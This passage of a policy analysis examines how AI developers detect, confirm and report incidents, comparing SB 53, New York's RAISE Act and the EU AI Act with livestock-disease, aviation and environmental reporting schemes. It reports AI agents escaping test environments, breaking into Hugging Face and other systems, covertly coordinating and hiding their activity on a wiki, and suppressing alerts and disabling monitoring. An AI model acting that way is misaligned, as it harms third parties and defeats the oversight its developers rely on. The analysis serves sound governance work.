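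This is reasonable evidence that people are more willing to test for disease when doing so does not close the farm. It is not evidence that the test finds outbreaks earlier, because none of these farms had an outbreak. Some of the demand for the test came from a rule that required samples from pigs on antibiotics, though a third of the farmers did not know about the rule. Many farmers said they would not use the test again unless someone else paid more of the cost.

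According to Wageningen University & Research's *Early warning testing for ASF and CSF in the Netherlands* (2026), vets can request a test for classical and African swine fever without consulting the food safety authority. The test is now free of laboratory charges, and the result does not lead to restrictions on the farm. Yet vets have sent in fewer than 50 samples a year since 2023, compared with samples from 156 farms in nine weeks in 2006. Some vets said that the required blood tubes expire quickly or that they had none with them, so the laboratory began accepting other kinds of sample. The lack of a nearby outbreak may also matter, but the vets' answers suggest that small inconveniences can deter testing even without laboratory charges or farm restrictions.

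If a separate test is available, people may also use it when they should be reporting a suspicion. Wageningen University & Research's *Fact sheet lists available diagnostics ASF and KVP* (2023) describes the Dutch authority's response, a factsheet on when to test and when to report. An AI regulator that let developers consult outside experts about a doubtful flag, without treating the request as a report, would likewise need to specify when to consult and when to report.

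### When too many reports arrive

Making reports less costly can lead to too many reports. *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies* (Saak and Hennessy, 2016) is about local health agencies that suspect an outbreak and can ask a state or federal agency for help. That agency can't investigate everywhere, so it allocates tests based on the symptoms that local agencies report.

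A local agency that gets a test can make a better decision about how to control the disease. But testing one area may leave another untested, and people in the untested area take fewer precautions and the disease can spread from there. Local agencies therefore have reasons both to exaggerate local symptoms and to play them down. In the model, they over-report when controlling the disease is cheap, under-report when it is expensive, and tell the truth in between.

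Over-reporting may increase as local agencies' own evidence becomes more precise. The best policy may be to subsidise requests for testing or to tax them, depending on the circumstances. A related paper, *Infectious Disease Detection with Private Information* (Saak and Hennessy, 2013), considers giving high-risk and low-risk applicants different priority, which may or may not require payments to keep their reports honest.

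For AI, the rough equivalent of the cost of controlling the disease is the pause or restriction that follows a report. Developers facing long pauses have reason to under-report. If a regulator switched to mild measures, some developers might start reporting everything, perhaps so they could later say they had warned the regulator.

Suppose five developers each forwarded every flag from the monitor in the earlier example. The regulator would receive about 5,000 reports a month, 45 of them real. If it had 20 investigators who each handled one report a day, it would need about a year to process them. If the developers forwarded only the flags that passed their own investigators' check, the regulator would receive about 90 reports, roughly 40 of them real, and finish in a week.

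Outside investigators are already scarce, and METR's initial agreement to examine Anthropic's four incidents lasts eight weeks. But developers do not yet compete for investigators as the local agencies in the model do, so under-reporting seems the more likely problem for now.

### Graded responses

A developer can avoid many unnecessary pauses by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. It could stop and investigate a single run after a flag, suspend one use of the model if the suspicion grows, and pause all training only once investigators have confirmed the incident. Cheaper measures have lower thresholds under the pausing rule. The table uses the earlier losses of $40 million for the developer and $1 billion in total, and the costs of the measures are invented.

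| Response | Cost | Developer's threshold | Regulator's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one run and investigate | $20,000 | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Suspend one use of the model | $2 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Pause all training | $20 million | 50% | 2% |

When the monitor raises a flag, at 0.9%, the developer would stop the run, but the regulator would want to suspend the use. After the investigators' check, at 45%, the developer would suspend the use, but the regulator would want to pause all training. Grading therefore makes early action worthwhile for the developer, though the regulator would want a stronger response at both stages.

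The table assumes that every measure averts the whole loss, which overstates the benefit of the cheaper ones. Stopping one run averts little of the loss if the same fault affects thousands of others.

Anthropic used a graded response in July 2026. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began reviewing its test runs, after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It confirmed the break-ins the next day. The restriction matched the suspected problem, which was in the environments used for those tests. If the evidence had pointed to a fault in the model itself, stopping one kind of test would have left the model in use elsewhere.

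The main objection to grading is that it allows delay. A developer that has to pause only once a flag is confirmed can put off confirming it, much as some farmers reportedly put off their reports until they had made their deliveries. OpenAI's disclosure framework already has a track with no fixed deadline for complex cases, where investigators can always ask for another test.

A deadline would help if missing it led to a stricter response. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alerts, for example, an unresolved flag leads to a pause. Such a rule causes some unnecessary restrictions. If investigators failed to resolve 2% of the 1,009 flags in time, the developer would suspend a use of the model about 20 times, at a total cost of $40 million. But the developer could reduce that cost by hiring more investigators, whereas without a deadline it may benefit from having too few.

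Deadlines also pressure investigators to close doubtful flags as false alarms, so someone outside the team should re-examine some of the closed ones. Random samples would rarely catch an isolated mistake. If investigators had wrongly closed one flag out of 991, a sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of including it. Sampling would work better against a developer that routinely closed flags without investigating, because most of the files would be empty. Preparing for outside review can also lead a company to find what it missed. Anthropic discovered the transcripts containing its fourth break-in while gathering material to share with METR.

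## Do reporting laws cover flagged behaviour?

Current reporting laws cover little of the behaviour that developers flag. They focus on events that injure people or cause serious damage, so a developer whose model escapes and harms nobody often has no clear duty to tell a government. California's law is in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a law with a more detailed code of practice. The maximum fines in the two American laws are far smaller than the cost of a pause.

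### What the three laws require

California's law is SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The May 2026 copy in the legal database CounselStack had the same definitions, and companies and researchers were still proposing amendments that autumn.

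New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, bringing the law closer to California's but keeping a much shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act sets a general reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines.

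| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Much the same four kinds | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
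| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the public sees | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 | Officials must protect confidential information |
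| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to order a halt | None | None | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market |

The New York column relies on summaries of the law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes who must report and to whom, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists the incidents and deadlines, and AlgeriaTech gives the penalties. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, only the state can enforce the reporting duty because the act gives private parties no right to sue.

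California's four kinds of incident are:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under conditions discussed below.

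A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

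A report to California must give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It need not include logs or explain the cause. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have reported the break-in, but the state is required to review only developers' reports. Under SB 53, every frontier developer has a duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so.

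### The Hugging Face breach and the German wiki

The two best-known cases of 2026 show how narrow these definitions are. The assessments in the table are interpretations of the legal texts, except for California's own view of the Hugging Face breach.

| Test | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| California: weights, with death or injury | No | No |
| California: catastrophic harm | No | No |
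| California: loss of control, with death or injury | Control lost, but nobody hurt | Control lost, but nobody hurt |
| California: deception of the developer | Arguable | Arguable, and a better fit |
| New York's original definition | Probably | Possibly |
| EU: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Unlikely |
| EU: other serious harm | Unlikely | Unlikely |

California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is hard to dispute for the first three kinds of incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision, as the definition of catastrophic risk describes, but the harm was far too small to meet it. Hugging Face said the agents opened only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked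 Hugging Face*.

The EU's code fits the breach better because it has a category for cyberattacks. Signatories must report these within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market may be an obstacle, since one of the models involved was an unreleased research model. But the code asks signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

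The wiki incident doesn't clearly fit any of the EU's categories. The agents defaced a nearly abandoned website, which is hardly serious harm to property. It is disputed whether they tried to hack it, but an attempt on such a site would probably not be a *serious* breach. The code lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess in advance, but it gives no deadline for reporting a loss of control that did no serious harm.

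New York's original definition could have covered both cases. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* quotes it, and, according to the National Law Review, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The event also had to suggest that the model could cause critical harm. An attack on another company would probably have met that condition, but the wiki posts might not have. New York replaced this definition with one close to California's less than four months before the Hugging Face breach.

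### Near misses

A test based on injury makes the duty to report depend partly on luck. Suppose an agent escapes from a training run, enters a hospital's network and copies some files. Nobody is hurt, so the first three parts of California's definition don't apply. If the same agent had corrupted a medication record and a patient had fallen ill, the developer would have had 15 days to report. The containment fault is the same in both cases, but other developers could learn from the first before anyone was hurt.

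SB 53 could cover such cases indirectly. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choice. A near miss could appear in the summary, but only if the developer thinks it changes the assessment. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight.

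A developer also violates SB 53 if it breaks its own framework. If OpenAI wrote its six-day and 12-day disclosure limits into its framework, California could fine it for missing them. Voluntary promises would then be enforceable, but this gives developers a reason to leave the more demanding ones out of their frameworks.

### The clause on deception

The fourth kind of incident in California's definition is the only one that requires no injury or damage, so it is the most likely to cover a flag from a training run. To qualify, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

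The exception for evaluations is sensible. Developers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and a law that required a report each time a model did would penalise the developers that test most. But the exception's limits are unclear. The Hugging Face agents were taking a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI designed to elicit hacking, not to see whether they would set up an unauthorised message board or evade the scorer. A developer's lawyer could still argue that breaking out of one computer system and into another is the behaviour a hacking test elicits.

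The word "deceptive" excludes some alarming conduct, such as an agent breaking out of its developer's controls through a software flaw without trying to hide it. The clause better fits the wiki agents, which shared ways to conceal their activity, even though their episode was the less damaging of the two.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. On a narrow reading, the deception itself must make a disaster with 50 victims or $1 billion of damage more likely, and posts on an old wiki don't do that. On a broad reading, the deception only has to show that a model is more dangerous than its developer had thought, as secret coordination between agents arguably does. The law doesn't specify which reading is correct, and the developer makes the first judgement. If the broad reading is correct, OpenAI should have reported the wiki within 15 days of discovering the deception. Reuters' sources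 said officials knew weeks before 4 September.

The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and the law does not specify whether an unconfirmed flag counts as a discovery. A developer that investigates slowly can argue that the period has not begun. New York's original text started the period when a developer learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred, but it is unclear whether a flag with a 45% chance of being real would meet that standard.

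Vague terms in reporting laws can stay vague for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

### How a report could still lead to a halt

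No American state's AI law gives officials the power to stop a model, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specifies when the system may start again.

A developer that reports to California therefore does not risk a halt under SB 53 itself. But the Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and those recipients can act under other laws. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models was an export-control measure. Perez notes that the government did not publish the order or state its legal basis, so developers cannot know what would trigger another.

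The attorney general can also sue. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and related incidents, claiming that the company had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants an injunction against further violations. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and stonewalling the state's investigation, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

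The suit could lead other developers to publish fewer incidents or more. The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, which suggests that publishing incidents gives the state evidence. But the state also faults OpenAI for what it didn't disclose. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, while telling investigators of more than 80.

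### Fines compared with pauses

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. The middle estimate for the cost of a two-week delay is $511 million, about 500 times the fine, so the fine has almost no effect on the decision to report. The table reuses the worked example in which a developer weighs a $300 million pause against the chance of discovery, and changes only the penalty for concealment.

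| Penalty for concealment | Reporting becomes cheaper when the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 85% |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for later violations) | 84% |
| $2 billion (roughly the EU's maximum) | 14% |

The EU figure is 3% of about $67 billion, which is a year's sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. It assumes that the incident falls within the law and that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which it might never do. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement history to judge from.

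California's fine applies to each violation, but even 80 unreported incidents would cost at most $80 million, if all of them qualified. The injunction is a more serious threat than the penalties in the lawsuit, which are lower still, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, those penalties would total $400,000, although it could count violations in other ways.

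A law that relies on small fines alone will therefore mostly produce reports from developers that expect to be found out or would have reported anyway. A clear legal duty may prompt others to report too, because managers may refuse to break it whatever the fine, and a company that breaks it may face angry customers and investors. But both pressures depend on the duty being clear, and SB 53's is unclear in the cases that matter here.

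Anthropic's June 2026 plan for federal legislation proposes larger penalties, with fines tied to a company's global annual revenue and raised for repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

### Employees who report

Employees can make it riskier for a developer not to report a flag, because they may know about one that no outsider could find. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report a violation of the law. Employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law are protected only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

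A developer may not punish a covered employee for taking such a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, the employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors see the disclosures each quarter, except those who are accused.

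Critics object mainly to how few people qualify. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. LawAI finds the term "covered employee" ambiguous and notes that the rules apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law. An engineer who comes across a suspicious log while doing other work cannot be sure of qualifying. Staff at an outside testing company have even weaker protection, because the rules restrict how frontier developers treat their own employees.

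The narrow definition of an incident makes this worse. If the wiki episode was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI did not break the reporting duty by not reporting it, so an ordinary employee had no violation to report. A covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee may safely tell, although the public learned from leaks to Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS.

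### Proposals to widen the duties

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

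The proposal would improve the law by addressing monitoring, so that a developer could no longer avoid its duties by not looking for problems. Another improvement is that the word "could" extends it to near misses. But it would cover only threats to other companies' confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, whereas the wiki case and a model that deceived its developer in a closed training run would not. The proposal would also cost OpenAI less than rivals with weaker monitoring, because OpenAI has already committed to monitoring of this kind. This may help explain the change of position, but it isn't a reason to reject the proposal.

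Federal bills would go further in some respects. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and three of its four triggers for an incident report don't require harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The broader draft it came from would send reports of critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. That department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, so developers might hesitate to give it evidence against their own models. If Congress passes such a law, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with it in place of the state's own reporting rules, provided the federal rules are at least as strict.

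In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace of development. The embedded evaluators may matter most for flagged behaviour, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see a flag before anyone decided whether it met a legal definition.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable to the existing law. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence, and the government checking their claims. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and treats how to sort that information as one of the state's main choices. These choices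 matter beyond California because SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. By contrast, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, together with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

### The case against broader duties

Broader duties would overwhelm the officials who receive the reports if developers had to forward every flag, as in the earlier example with 5,000 reports a month, but few people propose that. If each of five developers confirmed and reported 80 incidents a year, roughly the total that California attributes to OpenAI, the state would receive about eight reports a week, which a small team could read.

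A second objection is that companies that fear a fine may report anything doubtful, but have lawyers strip out the detail, so that they can later show they complied. SB 53's short form would make this easy, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the logs. Requiring more detail would help, but each report would take more work to prepare. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53, arguing that it diverts effort to "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That argument has weakened since models began breaking into real organisations, but it still has some force against a duty to report every trivial lapse.

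Reports can also expose secrets that could help attackers or rivals, such as exactly how a model escaped or how a training method works. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and officials must weigh trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. These rules do little to ease developers' other fear, that the attorney general will use a report in court.

A law could answer much of the first two objections by treating severe incidents and near misses differently. Developers would report severe incidents within days, and near misses in batches every few months with enough technical detail to be useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses a related choice between mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and how systems run by regulators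 differ from those run by other agencies. Developers who report near misses voluntarily would probably need some protection from legal consequences.

### How many reports have arrived

Nobody outside government appears to know how many reports California or the EU has received. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's official page for these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none as filed. New York will publish nothing until 2028, and the EU's AI Office does not appear to have released a count.

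California's first total will be hard to interpret. The state will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers won't be able to compare developers. A total of zero could mean that no model did anything dangerous, that developers hid what happened, or that almost nothing met the definition. The last is plausible on its own, since California decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The state learned of more than 80 OpenAI incidents through the attorney general's investigation.

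## Does protection from liability produce more reports?

Legal protection probably produces more reports, but mainly where the authorities might find the problem anyway. US pilots send NASA about 100,000 safety reports a year under a scheme that protects them from punishment. American industrial plants are more likely to report their environmental violations if they have immunity, and also if regulators have recently taken enforcement action against them. AI developers are harder to protect because many authorities can sue them, and even with legal protection they would still bear the cost of a pause.

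### What followed OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the first joint demand from US states came 13 days later. In a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including internal reviews, earlier break-ins and staff concerns about safeguards. They warned that losing the records could bring court sanctions. They also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of hacking test that had led to the break-in until it could show it was able to run such tests responsibly.

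Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, while Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, later sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. California opened a formal investigation, served its own subpoena and sued in November.

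Most of this would probably have happened even if OpenAI had said nothing, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

| Action | What prompted it | Could silence have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | The break-in, as the press, Hugging Face and OpenAI had described it | Only if nobody had identified the attacker |
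| Alabama's subpoena | The break-in | Only if nobody had identified the attacker |
| Senator Hawley's investigation | The break-in and METR's outside assessment of it | Perhaps in part |
| FTC inquiry | Concerns that predate the break-in, which made them more urgent | Probably not |
| California's lawsuit | The break-in, earlier safety promises and OpenAI's answers to the state | In part |

The FTC inquiry is the clearest case of a consequence that reporting did not cause. The Indian Express article *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites an unnamed person who said the agency took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure.

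OpenAI's openness affected what investigators asked for. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) defines the break-in partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post, and several of its 16 requests quote that post. For example, OpenAI had written that its models used exposed credentials on other public services, and Alabama demanded all materials on those cases. A vaguer post would have given the state fewer leads, although the state would still have found many of them in Hugging Face's technical report, which the subpoena also cites.

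Senator Hawley made similar use of the assessment by METR and Redwood Research, whose staff OpenAI had let in for six days. He cited its findings about the scale of the attack, then complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the assessors could not question the model behind 95% of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He also accused the company of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. The assessment doesn't settle that accusation, because it did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. OpenAI's openness did help it somewhat, because it could answer the senators by pointing to a detailed published report.

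### California's case against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows most clearly how a developer's reports, its failure to report enough and its earlier promises can all be used against it.

Some of the evidence in California's complaint came from OpenAI itself. The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control that the company admitted, and argues from them that the known attacks may be "just the tip of the iceberg". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered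 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state might never have learned of this without OpenAI's disclosure, so its use in court is a disadvantage of reporting.

The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes that, pointing to the June intrusion into an Australian government health-statistics portal, which OpenAI reported to that government only in September.

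The complaint also relies on OpenAI's public assurances, made before anything went wrong, that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring. The state says these statements were misleading because the company had missed or ignored signs of escape. Alabama's investigation uses a similar law against deceptive trade practices. A developer that had made no promises about its safeguards would be less exposed to such claims, so companies may respond to the lawsuits by saying less about how they test their models.

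Anthropic is a rough comparison, because it found its own break-ins and published them with little outside pressure. It received an FTC subpoena too, but California's complaint names only OpenAI. Authorities may treat a developer more gently when it finds and reports its own incidents, but Anthropic's break-ins were also smaller than an attack by about 700 agents, which could explain the difference just as well.

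A court can also order a developer to stop work, a power that no American state's AI law gives to officials. Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). A safe harbour that only waived fines would not protect a developer from such an order.

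No single state could offer enough protection either. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*, expects Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states. Even if California promised not to use a report against the developer that filed it, Alabama still could. Only Congress could give protection that binds every state.

### Lawyers and the written record

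Alabama has requested the identity of every OpenAI employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the request has no date limit and covers every test, not only the one that led to the break-in. Alabama also requested the related documents. Only weeks earlier, it had signed the 15-state letter demanding that OpenAI protect its whistleblowers.

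Investigators have good reason to want the names of people who objected, because those people can say what managers knew. But an engineer who expects a written concern to reach a state prosecutor may raise it in conversation instead. The company may prefer that too, since an unwritten warning is harder to use in court.

Companies can keep some internal documents out of lawsuits. Legal privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects an investigation that a company would have carried out anyway. After hackers stole data from the US bank Capital One in 2019, a court ordered the bank to give customers' lawyers a report by the security firm Mandiant, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without the lawsuits. To avoid this, a company can put its lawyers in charge from the first day and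 treat the whole investigation as preparation for a lawsuit.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied how legal privilege affects cyberattack investigations, interviewing more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing recommendations, restricted their direct contact with the company's staff and limited who in the company could see their conclusions. Engineers repairing a system might therefore never read how the attackers had got in. Interviews cannot show how common each practice is, but participants in different roles described the same pattern.

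An AI developer's lawyers would have the same reasons for caution. Reuters' sources alleged something similar at OpenAI, which the company denied. Avoiding written records also harms an AI investigation more than most, because distinguishing misalignment from a faulty set-up can require a detailed analysis of thousands of logged actions. Withholding a document as privileged does not hide everything about it. Alabama's subpoena, for example, requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with its author, recipients and date and a description of its subject.

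### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots to report such near misses.

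Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has no power to punish pilots.

A report goes through four steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened and fills in a detachable strip with a name and contact details.
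2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
4. Analysts remove other details that could identify people or companies, then may add the report to a public database.

The FAA promises not to use a report made to NASA, or information derived from it, in enforcement. If it learns of the same violation some other way, it can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have committed another one in the previous five years. The protection also excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department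 of Justice and reports of accidents to the responsible investigators, with names attached.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, but that total does not show how many pilots would have sent without the protection. A pilot who has drifted off altitude loses nothing by filing and gains a defence if the FAA noticed, so pilots probably file some reports just as a precaution. Still, pilots had not trusted the FAA's first attempt at a reporting programme, and the FAA had NASA collect the reports to fix that.

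The scheme would be hard to copy for AI because it protects individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake is mostly putting themselves at risk, whereas an engineer who reports that a model escaped may have done nothing wrong but exposes their employer to lawsuits and a pause. The engineer therefore needs protection from dismissal more than from fines. The programmes that airlines run with the FAA are closer to a developer's situation.

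Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. A report about a missed altitude could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but there are only a few frontier developers. A report about hundreds of agents attacking a platform for sharing models would identify the company however carefully the analysts edited it. An AI version of the pilots' reporting system could still work for more common behaviour, such as models tampering with their own tests, because several developers have seen it.

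### What happens when polluters confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers reduced fines to companies rather than individuals. Under its audit policy, which dates from 1995 and took its main present form in 2000, a company that finds and reports its own violation can avoid much of the fine. The EPA divides a fine into a part that reflects the seriousness of the violation and a part that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules. It waives all of the first part if the company found the violation through systematic audits or monitoring, and 75% if the company found it in some other way. It can still collect the second part.

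Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the seriousness of the violation would add an $800,000 fine. If the factory finds the problem in a routine audit and reports it, it pays $200,000 instead of $1 million. If a worker notices the problem by chance and the factory reports it, it pays $400,000. Either way, it pays at least what it saved, so it doesn't profit from the violation.

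The company must report within 21 days of discovery, repair the problem, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. It must have found the violation before a regulator or an outside complainant was likely to. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

The AI cases of 2026 would have differed sharply on two of these conditions. In the table, publication counts as a report to a regulator, and each case is assumed to have broken a rule.

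| Case | Did the developer find it without outside help? | Time from discovery to publication | Discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No | One day | No |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Yes | Six days | Probably |
| OpenAI model's use of an exposed API key | Apparently | 114 days | No |
| German wiki | Unclear | Weeks, and only after Reuters published | Doubtful |

An AI version of the EPA's policy would have to drop one condition, which denies a penalty discount for violations that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires. If California required developers to monitor training runs, as OpenAI has proposed, a similar condition would exclude most of what the monitors found.

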